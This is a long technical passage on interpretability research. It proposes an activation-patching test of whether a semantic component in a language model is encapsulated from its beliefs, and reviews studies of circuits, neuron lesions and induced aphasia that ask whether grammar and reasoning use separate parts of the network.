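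Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. To make a model write more cheerfully, a researcher can take its average activations on cheerful texts, subtract its average activations on gloomy ones, and add the difference to the residual stream while the model writes.

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a prediction about a network's output. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. While the network processes 1 + 2 + 3, the researcher replaces the activations thought to represent the first sum with the corresponding activations from 4 + 5 + 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 12, since 4 + 5 = 9 and 9 + 3 = 12.

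### Building the test

Most readers of the sentence "Marta watched the Dutch train with the telescope" assume that Marta was using the telescope. Somebody who believed that every Dutch train has a telescope on its roof might well read "with the telescope" as describing the train. A fair test requires a belief like this one, which is about the world and doesn't change what any word means, but would help a reader choose between the two structures.

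The first step is to find a component that carries sentence meaning. Attribution patching can suggest candidates, and activation patching can then test them. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" are a good pair for this test because they contain the same words. The researchers run the model on one sentence, insert the candidate's activity from the other, and ask who was running away. The answer should match the sentence that the inserted activity came from. Inserting activity from a paraphrase of the first sentence, such as "It was the cat that the dog chased", should not change the model's answer for that sentence.

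Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. The dog and cat sentences can test all three. The candidate component's activity should differ between the two sentences, the model's answer should depend on that difference, and patching the component should be able to make the model misunderstand who chased whom.

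The candidate component must also come late enough in the network to receive the belief. Otherwise its position alone would prevent the belief from affecting it, and the experiment could not show whether training had produced a component that is unaffected by beliefs available to it.

In the second step, the researchers change a belief outside the component and check that the model's behaviour changes. They might edit the weights that store the fact or alter the activity where the model retrieves it. The model should then say that Dutch trains have telescopes on their roofs when asked in several wordings, and infer that an astronomer might want to borrow a telescope. To test a goal in the same way, the researchers could train or steer a model to favour rail travel and check that it recommends trains in conversations about other things.

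The third step is to run the sentence about Marta again and check whether the component's output has changed. The output is what the component adds to the residual stream, recorded before later layers process it. The model's final answer is not a suitable measure, because later layers could change it even if the component's output stayed the same.

A change in the component's output may also be too small or in the wrong direction to affect anything. So in the fourth step, the researchers take the component's output from the altered model and insert it into the original one, then do the reverse. After each run they ask the model who or what had the telescope. The table shows the answers expected in two cases: the belief changes the reading entirely through the component, or it acts only after the component has produced its output.

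| Component's output comes from | Rest of the model | Answer if belief acts through the component | Answer if belief acts only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original | Marta | Marta |
| Altered model | Altered | The train | The train |
| Original model | Altered | Marta | The train |
| Altered model | Original | The train | Marta |

The two explanations predict different results only when the component's output and the rest of the model come from different versions. Real results may well fall in between, with the belief acting partly through the component and partly after it. The test could also miss an effect. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), when researchers disable one pathway in a network, others can compensate, so the behaviour stays the same. If a second pathway also computes the sentence's structure, restoring the component's old output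 may change nothing, even though the belief had altered that output.

These four steps test encapsulation. To test dissociation, the researchers must also damage the component and check whether the model's beliefs survive. The tasks used for this check must require very little language, so that the model doesn't fail just because it can't understand the questions. The model could complete a bare two-column list of countries and capitals or, if it handles images, match pictures of trains with pictures of roofs. The researchers could also use a probe to look for the belief in the model's internal activity. For comparison, they should do the same amount of damage elsewhere in the network. They should also confirm that damaging the component impairs the model's reading of the dog and cat sentences.

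### A worked example with invented numbers

Some movement in the component's output is to be expected, so the researchers need a scale for judging it. Let D be the mean distance between the component's outputs in two conditions, averaged over many sentences. They measure D for paraphrases, which should move the output very little, and for changes of meaning, which should move it a lot. They then place the effect of the belief change between these two values:

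penetration = (D for a belief change − D for a paraphrase) / (D for a meaning change − D for a paraphrase)

The value is 0 if changing the belief affects the output no more than rewording the sentence does, and 1 if it affects the output as much as changing the sentence's meaning does.

As an invented example, suppose D is 0.05 for a paraphrase and 0.80 for a change of meaning. If D for a belief change is 0.06, penetration is 0.01 divided by 0.75, or about 0.01, and the component is nearly encapsulated with respect to that belief. If D for a belief change is 0.30, penetration is 0.25 divided by 0.75, or about 0.33, so the belief change has moved the output a third of the way from a paraphrase to a different meaning.

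The measure is only illustrative, and averages can hide large effects on individual sentences. Suppose the new belief completely changes the component's reading of one sentence in ten, with a distance of 0.80, and leaves the other nine unchanged. The mean distance is then 0.08 and penetration is only 0.04. Researchers should therefore also publish the results for individual sentences.

The paraphrase baseline can also hide small effects, because a paraphrase changes the words while the belief test repeats the same sentence word for word. An unaltered model should give practically the same output when it processes the same sentence twice. So a belief distance of 0.03 could be a real effect, but the formula would give a penetration of about −0.03. As a second baseline, the researchers can implant an unrelated belief of a similar kind, such as that Dutch trains have blue seats, and measure how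 far that moves the output.

A small value does not by itself establish encapsulation, because an experiment can miss a modest effect, as the studies of ambiguous words such as "bugs" showed. An equivalence test guards against this mistake. Researchers decide in advance how much penetration they would regard as negligible, perhaps 0.05 in either direction, and claim encapsulation only if the data rule out anything larger. An estimate of 0.01 would pass with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.03, but would fail with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, because penetration of 0.10 would still be compatible with the data.

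The limit of 0.05 is arbitrary unless something justifies it. Researchers can use the patching step to choose it, by inserting larger and larger movements into the original model and noting how large one has to be before any answer changes.

### Facts in the prompt and changes made by training

A proper test has to put the belief or goal into the model by some route other than the prompt, such as editing the model, even though it would be much easier to write "Dutch trains have telescopes on their roofs" at the top of the prompt. A statement in the prompt is part of the input, like the opening of the story about the peanut, so a component that used it could still be encapsulated from everything in the model's memory. The same is true of a goal that researchers supply as a written instruction.

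A belief can also change the component's input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in vision research, where people's success at golf seems to affect how large the hole looks to them. Sceptics attribute this to attention, because things tend to look larger and closer when people attend to them. In a transformer, a new belief could cause earlier attention heads to pass the component information from different words. Researchers can check for this by holding those heads' attention patterns at their old values and seeing whether the output still changes. If it doesn't, they have to decide whether the heads are part of the component. If the heads are part of it, the belief has penetrated the component. Otherwise, the belief has only changed which parts of the text the component receives.

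Retraining a model on new facts creates a different difficulty, because the training may alter the component's own weights. Philosophers call this slow reshaping by experience "diachronic penetration", and it may explain why the Müller-Lyer illusion varies between cultures. Encapsulation rules out synchronic penetration, in which a belief affects a system during processing. As the encyclopedia explains, some philosophers use the term "diachronic module" for a system that develops differently in different surroundings, as the language system does in children who grow up speaking Dutch or Chinese. If a retrained model interprets the sentence about Marta differently, its component may therefore have changed during training and still be as encapsulated as before.

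Researchers can check whether retraining changed the component itself by putting its original weights back into the retrained model. If the old output returns, the component had changed. If the output still differs, something outside the component is affecting it. This isn't conclusive either, since training may also have altered the early layers that turn words into vectors and pass them on. A cleaner method is to leave every weight alone and change the belief by altering the model's activations. Researchers can then turn the new belief on for one sentence and off for the next, without any development taking place in between.

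Whatever the method, a change in the component's output counts as cognitive penetration only if it makes sense given the belief. The encyclopedia requires the influence to work "in a semantically coherent way". A belief that trains carry telescopes penetrates the component if it makes the component treat the telescope as part of the train, but if it scrambles the output for unrelated sentences, such as ones about soup, the researchers have probably just damaged the model.

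### Activity outside the normal range

Altering a network's activity risks pushing it outside the range it has on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often do this. For example, suppose the natural activity for one class of inputs fills a circle of radius 1. If a researcher combines the horizontal coordinate of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point, the resulting point lies about 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues proved that exhaustively patching single coordinates will produce points outside the natural region for every shape except a box lined up with the axes.

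They then examined three popular methods in real networks, one of which added an average difference between two conditions, much as steering does. All three produced activity that differed measurably from the networks' natural activity. This does not make the methods invalid. If the unnatural part does not affect later layers, it is harmless for many purposes, though it could still mislead someone studying the calculations in between.

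A toy network in the same paper shows that an intervention can produce the expected answer through a route the network never normally uses. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B using three intermediate units. Natural A inputs activate either the first unit or the second, and no natural input activates the third. When the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to B inputs, the network classifies them as A, but for one of the two kinds of B input, it does so with only the third unit active. When Grant and colleagues pushed the altered activity back into the natural range for A, the network could no longer use this route and the classification no longer changed.

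An intervention like this could make a component look penetrable when it isn't. Steering a model towards the belief about telescopes might activate a pathway into the component that the model doesn't normally use, which would change the component's output for reasons unrelated to how the model normally handles beliefs. An intervention could also make a penetrable component look encapsulated, because some unnatural changes have no visible effect in the contexts researchers test but alter behaviour in other contexts.

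Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves activity from its natural range, and repeat the intervention in many contexts. They also trained an intervention method to keep activity closer to natural examples. On an artificial task, this reduced one measure of the gap between altered and natural activity from 0.032 to 0.007 without making the interventions less accurate. They caution that a smaller gap makes hidden routes less likely but does not rule them out.

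### Causal abstraction and its critics

The test depends on researchers being able to identify which of the network's activity makes up the component. Causal abstraction is an influential account of what would justify that identification. On this account, a network carries out an algorithm if researchers can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable and changing its matching part have corresponding effects.

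Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Participants see two pairs of pictures and judge whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, researchers take the activity thought to represent whether the first pair matches, swap it between trials, and check whether the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts. The percentage of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a score of 100 per cent makes the algorithm a faithful description of the network for the swaps tried.

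In a network trained on this task, no group of neurons corresponded neatly to the algorithm's variables. Researchers found a match only after rotating the space of activity, so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions spanning many neurons. Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically by training them to make the swaps succeed. A semantic component could also be a set of directions, and a search among individual neurons would then miss it.

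Rotation is a simple way to redescribe a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers any reversible map, however complicated. It proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, such maps can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. One assumption is that no layer loses information about the input. A sufficiently complicated map can use that information to compute a variable, even if the network never computes it.

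Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. One used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". With a complicated map, the swaps succeeded 100 per cent of the time in untrained language models with random weights. They also worked in two small trained models that couldn't do the task. A larger model began to master the task only around step 3,000 of training, but the most complicated map gave nearly perfect results at every stage. Linear maps, which include rotations, came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly tracked how well the model did the task.

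Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that it will work on new inputs. But the maps in their experiments did work on held-out examples. The more convincing reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues accept that an account of implementation depends on which maps it allows, and report that nobody has yet found a variable that a large pretrained language model encodes non-linearly. Small recurrent networks do sometimes use non-linear codes, so the restriction is reasonable for language models but could turn out to be wrong.

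A complicated map could make a test of encapsulation misleading. Even if belief and meaning are thoroughly mixed in a layer, the words of the sentence are still recoverable from it, and a powerful map could work out the literal meaning from those words. Its output would then stay the same when the belief changes, because the words do. The researchers would mistake the map's own computation for an encapsulated semantic component in the model. They can reduce this risk by using a linear map, fixing it before they change any belief, and showing that patching along it affects the model's answers.

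Researchers can also check their results against untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using standard statistics, they found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. The paper similarly reports that a simple probe could, to some extent, tell positive from negative film reviews in a language model with random weights. It recommends repeating the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the network and on partly trained copies. If a "semantic component" in the random copy scores as well as the one in the trained model, researchers can't use the score to infer what training produced.

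*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that interchange intervention accuracy also assumes that the activity behind different variables is separate, which may not be true of real networks. If the same neurons carry both meaning and belief, a swap intended to change one may also change the other.

### When patching a direction misleads

Even a linear map can give a misleading result. Makelov and colleagues describe an MLP layer with two directions. Activity along one differs between two sentences, but nothing later in the network uses it. Activity along the other could change the model's answer, but it is the same for both sentences. Suppose an automatic search for the direction that carries meaning settles on the diagonal between them. Patching along the diagonal picks up the difference from the unused direction and transfers part of it to the one that affects the answer.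 If the sentences differ by 4 units along the unused direction, the patch adds 2 units along the other. The answer changes as though the researchers had found where the model stores the meaning, although the layer doesn't transmit that meaning in normal processing.

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and found examples of it in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They also linked it to a common method of editing facts, which makes a small change to the weights of one layer. Such an edit can change the model's answer by activating a dormant pathway, even if the layer never stored the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that researchers have found where the belief is stored, and they need to know this before they can claim that the belief lies outside the semantic component.

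Wu and colleagues rejected the word "illusion". In their view, activity in a healthy network naturally varies along directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that carries information will often include an ignored part. In a toy network that copies its input, they tested a direction that Makelov and colleagues regarded as clearly genuine. Patching a 5 into the network while it was processing a 1 changed its output to 5. When they removed the ignored part of the direction, the same patch gave only 1.8, so the test for illusions would class this direction as an illusion. The patches in GPT-2's MLP layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time, which Wu and colleagues took as a failure to find any structure.

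Their toy example shows that removing the ignored part is not a reliable test of whether a direction is genuine. But the example does not remove the worry about dormant routes, because a claim of encapsulation is about what happens without intervention. Researchers can avoid this problem by patching the component's entire output instead of one direction within it. If they need a narrower target, they can use directions in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues argue are less prone to the problem than directions inside an MLP layer.

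### How far existing experiments go

Han and colleagues did something close to the first and last steps of the test. They used attribution patching to find the neurons that mattered most for each of 46 language and reasoning tasks, then disabled each set and measured the effect on all the other tasks. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, which are small parts of a network that can perform a task with the rest of the network disabled. This is a stricter standard than showing that damaging a part causes failure, because the part must be sufficient for the task as well as necessary.

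The full test would change a belief and measure whether a component's output changed. Neither group did this, so their results are more relevant to dissociation than to encapsulation. It is also unclear whether they found a semantic component. One of the language tasks that Han and colleagues used requires the model to switch from "is" to "are" when "the key" becomes "the keys". A neuron could be essential for choosing the verb without helping to work out what the sentence means.

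## Do grammar and reasoning depend on different parts of the network?

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and four colleagues argued that a model that uses language as people do would probably need separate mechanisms for formal competence, which includes grammar, and functional competence, which includes reasoning. Engineers could build in this separation, for example by connecting a language model to a separate memory or calculator, or it could emerge during training. Mahowald and colleagues granted that a system without this division could in theory behave the same way.

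Part of their case was that the models of the time wrote nearly flawless English but reasoned unreliably. That gap has since narrowed. The six open models that Han and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged between 81 and 85 per cent in every domain, whether the tasks concerned grammar, arithmetic, physical objects or other people. The tasks were short and fairly easy, but the scores mean that poor reasoning is no longer much evidence for or against separate parts for grammar and reasoning, so researchers have to look inside the network to settle the question.

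### The evidence from brains

The rest of the case comes from neuroscience. Researchers scan people's brains during a language task and, say, a mathematical one, and check whether the same regions become active. A set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds whenever people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code, listen to music or think about what somebody else is thinking.

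Brain damage gives stronger evidence, because it shows what people can do without a region. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and handle complicated social situations. Semantic dementia has roughly the opposite effect. Patients can still speak but struggle with questions that depend on knowledge of the world, such as what colour pumpkins usually are, even when researchers use pictures instead of words.

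The pictures rule out the possibility that the patients know about pumpkins and merely fail to understand the question. Researchers can't make this check with a model that handles only text, which is a weakness of most of the experiments below. Semantic dementia is also the nearest human case to language without belief, but it falls short of the evidence that a defender of a separate semantic component would want. Fluent speech shows that grammar can survive a loss of knowledge, but the speaker may no longer understand what sentences mean.

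Mahowald and colleagues counted the meanings of words, and the way these combine into the meaning of a sentence, as formal competence, because the brain's language network responds to both. They counted general knowledge about things as functional competence. Their proposal therefore implies that a semantic component would be inside the language system with grammar, and perhaps mixed up with it, since neither the brain nor language models seem to process grammar and meaning in clearly separate places. The language network also appears to process language only up to the level of the clause, while other regions put together the plot of a story.

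Some neuroscientists disagree with this account. Hanna and colleagues cite Elliot Murphy and Oscar Woolnough, who think it relies too heavily on brain scans, and a paper in which Stephanie Forkel and Peter Hagoort (whose team ran the experiment about Dutch trains) question whether formal and functional language use can be separated at all. But a model might have the division even if the brain lacks it, or vice versa.

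### Neurons that prefer sentences

Neuroscientists find the language network with a procedure called a localiser. They compare a person's brain activity while reading well-formed sentences with their activity while reading lists of non-words, and select the areas that respond more to the sentences. Regions that handle vision respond about equally to both, so the comparison excludes them.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and two colleagues applied the same procedure to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They selected the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and non-words. These neurons predicted human brain activity better than randomly chosen ones did, and setting them to zero made the models perform worse. According to Han and colleagues, this drop in performance showed that the neurons matter for language tasks, but AlKhamissi's team got mixed results when it looked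 for reasoning neurons in the same way.

Hanna and colleagues do not think the lesions show that the team found a language network. In most language models, a few neurons are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activity is likely to pick them up, whatever they do. Models are also unusually sensitive to changes in these neurons, and just storing their values with less precision can ruin a model. Setting them to zero would therefore damage everything the model does, including its language.

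This alternative explanation is unproven, but comparing the selected neurons with random ones can't rule it out, because a random sample would contain few of these outliers. Researchers could test it by replacing the selected neurons' activity with natural values instead of zeros, and by checking whether the damage spares tasks that need no language.

The localiser has another limitation for the question of meaning and belief, because sentences differ from lists of non-words in several ways at once. A neuron that responds more to "Dutch trains are yellow" than to a list of non-words might be responding to the grammar, the word meanings or the fact about trains, so the localiser can pick out all three kinds of neuron without distinguishing between them.

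### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues (*Computational Linguistics*, 2026) compared the circuits for individual tasks in five models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. None of the models had received the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Five tasks tested formal competence. The models had to match a verb to its subject, continue "The heroine went home because" with "she", use words like "ever" only where the grammar allows them, complete "Roses are a type of" with "flower", and form the plural of invented words such as "trult". The other five tested functional competence. The models had to work out who received a bottle of water, remember which object was in which box, report the colour of one object among several, give a year later than the year a war began, and name a country's capital.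 They also had to name the country when given its capital.

To find a circuit, the team treated each attention head and each MLP as a node, and each route by which one node's output reaches a later node as an edge. They estimated every edge's importance from 500 examples with a refined form of attribution patching, which measures the gradient at several points between the two inputs. They then kept the most important edges and gave all the others the activity they would have on an altered input, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet". If the circuit really does the task, the model should still write "are". The measure of success is called faithfulness:

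faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on the altered input) / (whole model's score − score on the altered input)

As an invented example, suppose that the whole model favours plural verbs by 0.90, and that on the altered input it favours singular ones, scoring −0.80. If the circuit alone scores 0.65, its faithfulness is (0.65 + 0.80) / (0.90 + 0.80), or about 0.85. In the actual study, the team stopped adding edges when faithfulness reached 0.85. The resulting circuit for matching verbs to subjects contained on average 0.71 per cent of a model's edges, and the one for coloured objects 3.00 per cent.

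If a model has one language system separate from everything else, two formal circuits should share many edges, and a formal circuit should share hardly any with a functional one. The team measured overlap by dividing the number of edges in both circuits by the number in either. The median was 0.15 for two formal circuits, 0.11 for two functional ones and 0.11 for mixed pairs. These medians are well above what randomly selected edges would give, but they differ only slightly. Only closely related tasks overlapped much. The two capital tasks reached 0.43, and the three tasks about keeping track of people and objects averaged 0.27. When the team grouped the circuits by similarity, the war-years task fell with the grammar tasks, and the roses task with those about people and objects.

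The team found no sign that the functional circuits simply included the formal ones in order to read the questions, which were all in English. Functional circuits contained some of the smaller formal circuits but covered others poorly, such as the one for "ever". The team also tried two tasks that contain no language: sums written in digits, in one model, and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average. Much of the overlap consisted of MLPs, from the first layers to the last, all of which appeared in every circuit. Leaving out these MLPs cut the circuits to half their size or less but reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

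The team got a different answer when, instead of counting shared edges, they ran one task's circuit on another task and measured its faithfulness there. A formal circuit recovered a median of 0.11 of the model's performance on another formal task, and a functional circuit recovered 0.14 on another functional task. When the circuit and the task were of different kinds, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. Grouping the tasks by these scores put all five formal tasks together, apart from the functional ones, with the two capital tasks in a small group of their own. The separation was clearer when the team repeated the analysis with whole components or single neurons instead of edges.

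Two circuits can share few edges and still perform part of each other's task, because some edges matter more than others. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and 10 in common. Their overlap is 10 out of 190, or about 0.05. If those 10 carry most of the information about singular and plural, each circuit could still do a good part of the other's task. Hanna and colleagues reasonably see this as grounds for taking the second measure seriously, since a mechanism is more than a list of parts. But the scores are low in absolute terms. A typical formal circuit recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task, which suggests that formal tasks have something in common but don't all use the same circuit.

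### Neurons for 46 tasks

Han and colleagues found a much sharper division. They tested six models on eight language tasks, 20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code, nine about physical objects and nine about people. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, had between 24 and 123 billion parameters, and were all trained as assistants. For each task, the team took the 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons that contributed most to the right answer, about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons per model.

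Two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average, and two from different domains by 3.0 per cent. If each list had 2,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. A program sorted the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps, and its groups matched the team's four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

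Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which could produce the same pattern. To test this, the team sorted the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead. The best of four methods scored 0.39, and in each case the neurons carried information about the domains beyond what the prompts' wording provided.

The team then disabled the neurons for one task and tested the model on another. The losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

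| Neurons disabled | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic, logic and code | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical objects | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| People | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The difference for tasks about people was not statistically significant. Language was the most clearly separate domain, and the separation held in both directions, which neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. Disabling the neurons for other domains lowered scores on the language tasks by only 0.4 points.

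The method of disabling neurons makes the result look a little stronger than it is. The team gave the neurons the activity they would have on a slightly altered version of the same problem, such as 86 + 16 in place of 86 + 15, rather than switching them off. Because both versions have the same structure, a neuron that helps the model recognise an addition problem would still do so after the swap. The method removes only the information that distinguishes the two versions, so it could leave most of the language processing in a reasoning task untouched.

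To check this, the team also set the neurons to zero, or to their average activity, in one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B. Setting language neurons to zero lowered scores on other language tasks by 8.5 points and on tasks in other domains by 0.7. Setting them to their average activity lowered scores by 6.2 and 0.6 points. Language tasks still lost more than other tasks, but the damage to language was much smaller than before, so these results are weaker evidence of what happens when a model loses its language altogether.

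In one example, the team asked the same model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With many of its language neurons set to zero, the model correctly explained that the heated band would pull back more weakly, but it made mistakes in grammar and word forms. With the neurons for physical reasoning set to zero, it wrote good English but got the physics wrong.

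As a control, the team identified the most important neurons for each task in the smallest version of GPT-2 and measured how much they overlapped. GPT-2 scored 77 per cent on the language tasks but between 3 and 9 per cent on the rest. Guessing would give 25 per cent, because a model has to answer both versions of a problem correctly. GPT-2 scored lower because it usually gave the same answer to both. Its neurons showed no clear division between the tasks about arithmetic, objects and people. If the division in the large models came from the wording of the tasks, it should have appeared in GPT-2 as well.

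The comparison with GPT-2 is a good control for the three kinds of reasoning, but a poor one for the split between language and everything else, because GPT-2 also showed that split. Han and colleagues take the split as a sign that organisation appears where a model is competent, which may be right. But a model that can't do the reasoning tasks has no reasoning machinery for its language neurons to be separate from, so the split in GPT-2 could also come from differences between the materials. The evidence from disabling neurons doesn't have this weakness, since the large models could do the tasks.

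### Why the two studies differ

The set-ups differ in nearly every respect, and nobody has yet run both methods on the same models and tasks, so the reasons for the disagreement are partly guesswork.

| | Hanna and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, of 2 to 8 billion parameters, without assistant training | Six, of 24 to 123 billion parameters, with assistant training |
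| What they compared | Mainly connections between components | Neurons inside MLPs |
| How many they kept | Enough to recover 85 per cent of performance | The top 0.1 per cent |
| Parts that work against the right answer | Included | Left out |
| Language tasks | Five, of which two turn on singular and plural | Eight, of which five turn on singular and plural |
| Overlap of similar tasks | 0.15 (formal tasks) | 0.129 (all four domains) |
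| Overlap of dissimilar tasks | 0.11 | 0.030 |

The cut-off probably explains much of the difference between the studies' results. When Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent, overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them, a ratio of 1.4. Hanna and colleagues' figures of 0.15 and 0.11 give nearly the same ratio. The match may be a coincidence, because the two sets of numbers measure different things and longer lists are bound to overlap more. But it is consistent with the few most important neurons for a task being specialised and the many less important ones serving many tasks. If so, a study that looks for everything a task needs would find more overlap than one that selects only the most important neurons.

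Disabling the longer lists supports this. In Qwen2.5-32B, knocking out the top 5 per cent for one task lowered scores by 43.0 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 16.6 points on tasks in other domains. The difference is clear, but a loss of 16.6 points means that abilities in other domains were also impaired.

The choice of language tasks also affects how unified grammar appears. Three of Han and colleagues' eight tasks test nearly the same thing, the choice of noun after "this" or "these", with regular nouns, with irregular nouns, and with an adjective in between. Another tests the choice of a singular or plural verb, and another the singular or plural of an invented word. Kryvosheieva and colleagues reported in December 2025 that *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, where agreement means matching one word's form to another's.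 Tasks that test agreement should therefore share neurons, and a set with many such tasks will look more unified than grammar as a whole. Hanna and colleagues' more varied set gave a hint of this sharing, since their circuits for verbs, invented plurals and "ever" formed a cluster.

Even so, the language tasks in the larger study had an average overlap of only 9.9 per cent, or about 360 neurons shared between two lists of the 2,000 most important. The two studies agree more on this point than their abstracts suggest, since neither found a single set of parts that handles all of language. Han and colleagues also found that the important neurons for language are rarely important for anything else, with an overlap of 1.0 per cent.

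Model size may matter, but there is little sign of it among the large models. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them was 3.5 in the smallest of the six models and 4.3 in the largest, and it was highest, at 5.9, in a model with 32 billion parameters. Any effect of size would therefore have to occur in models with fewer than 24 billion parameters.

### Lesions that imitate aphasia

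*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes language in these models as densely entangled, which seems at first to contradict all this. The researchers tried to induce symptoms of two forms of aphasia in 11 models of up to 13 billion parameters. They chose Broca's aphasia, which causes halting, fragmented speech with broken grammar, and Wernicke's aphasia, which causes fluent speech that makes little sense.

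The team trained a classifier on recordings of people with and without aphasia who retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also trained it to recognise the endless repetition, stray brackets and other garbage that damaged models often produce. They then switched off attention heads in the model, starting with those whose individual removal made its story look most aphasic, until the classifier gave the intended diagnosis a probability above 50%, and restored every head that didn't need to be off. This worked in 54 of 66 attempts. One Llama-2 model with 101 heads switched off could still confirm that it knew the story of Cinderella but could no longer produce a coherent sentence when telling it.

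The lesions that produce the two kinds of aphasia overlap. For the same model and story, a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one, and overall the two lesions shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. When removing a head made the story more like Broca's aphasia, it nearly always made it more like Wernicke's as well. This overlap is compatible with a division between language and reasoning. If anything, the neuroscientists' account of the brain would predict it, since on that account the language network handles grammar and word meaning together.

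The lesions are too unstable to show whether grammar and meaning share machinery, even though one kind of aphasia mainly damages grammar and the other mainly damages sense. On other prompts, the damaged models' language was generally worse, but the intended type of aphasia appeared in only one of 184 answers. Restoring a single head usually turned the story into garbage instead of bringing back normal speech. A lesion that produces Wernicke's aphasia only when the model tells one particular story has probably not removed a mechanism for meaning.

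Steering gave more consistent results. The team steered the models with the difference between their average activity on transcripts from patients and on transcripts from healthy speakers. Two experts then judged the output, and at least one recognised the intended type in about two thirds of the ungarbled answers to new prompts. The directions for the two types were very similar (cosine 0.79 to 0.90, where 1 means identical), and the small difference between them set the types apart.

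The study provides little evidence about knowledge. It tested knowledge only with two sets of multiple-choice questions, on global facts and world history, and a typical lesion reduced the probability of the correct answer by more than half. But the damaged models also correctly answered a median of only 4 out of 15 simple questions on comprehension and repetition, compared with 8.5 when intact. They may have lost the facts or the ability to understand the questions, and the results don't show which.

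Other researchers disagree about whether damaged models resemble patients with aphasia at all. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes a study by Yang and colleagues (2026), who damaged different layers of models that name pictures. Damage to early layers left the models unable to answer, damage to middle layers made them choose wrong but related words, and damage to late layers made them invent words. Together, these errors could reproduce the profiles of individual patients. Roll and colleagues (2026) used a broader set of written tests and concluded that the models' errors don't really look like human aphasia. Yang and colleagues' results are suggestive because mistakes about meaning and mistakes about word form came from damage at different depths, but picture naming involves single words, not sentences.

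### What the language neurons probably do

The strongest result so far, Han and colleagues' double dissociation, is about grammar. Both main studies test word meaning with only one task, which Han and colleagues adapted from Hanna and colleagues. The model sees something like "sapphires, and other" and has to write "gems". Whether this tests knowledge of a word or knowledge of stones is open to dispute, as it is for the link between wheels and axles. The circuits don't help to decide, because the task grouped with keeping track of people and objects when circuits were compared by shared edges, but with grammar when they were compared by how well they could perform each other's tasks.

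Neither study has a task that isolates the meaning of a whole sentence, such as who chased whom. Several tasks require it, but the researchers classed these as functional. For example, a model given the sentence "Alice gave a bottle of water to Bob" has to work out what happened before it can say who has the bottle.

There is also reason to doubt that the language neurons compute sentence meaning. If they did, disabling them should damage performance on every task whose questions are in words, but it lowered scores on those tasks by less than half a point. These neurons more likely help the model choose the right form for the next word, which would also explain why the answer about the rubber band had sound physics but bad grammar.

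The method would favour such neurons anyway, because Han and colleagues measured importance at the last token before the answer, where the model is about to pick a word. It could easily miss neurons that worked out the sentence's meaning at earlier words. Han and colleagues suggest that language neurons in the early layers analyse the text and pass the result to the reasoning neurons. This is plausible, since only language neurons appear in the early layers in significant numbers. But if so, disabling them should have harmed reasoning more than it did, unless other neurons took over the analysis or the swap left it intact.

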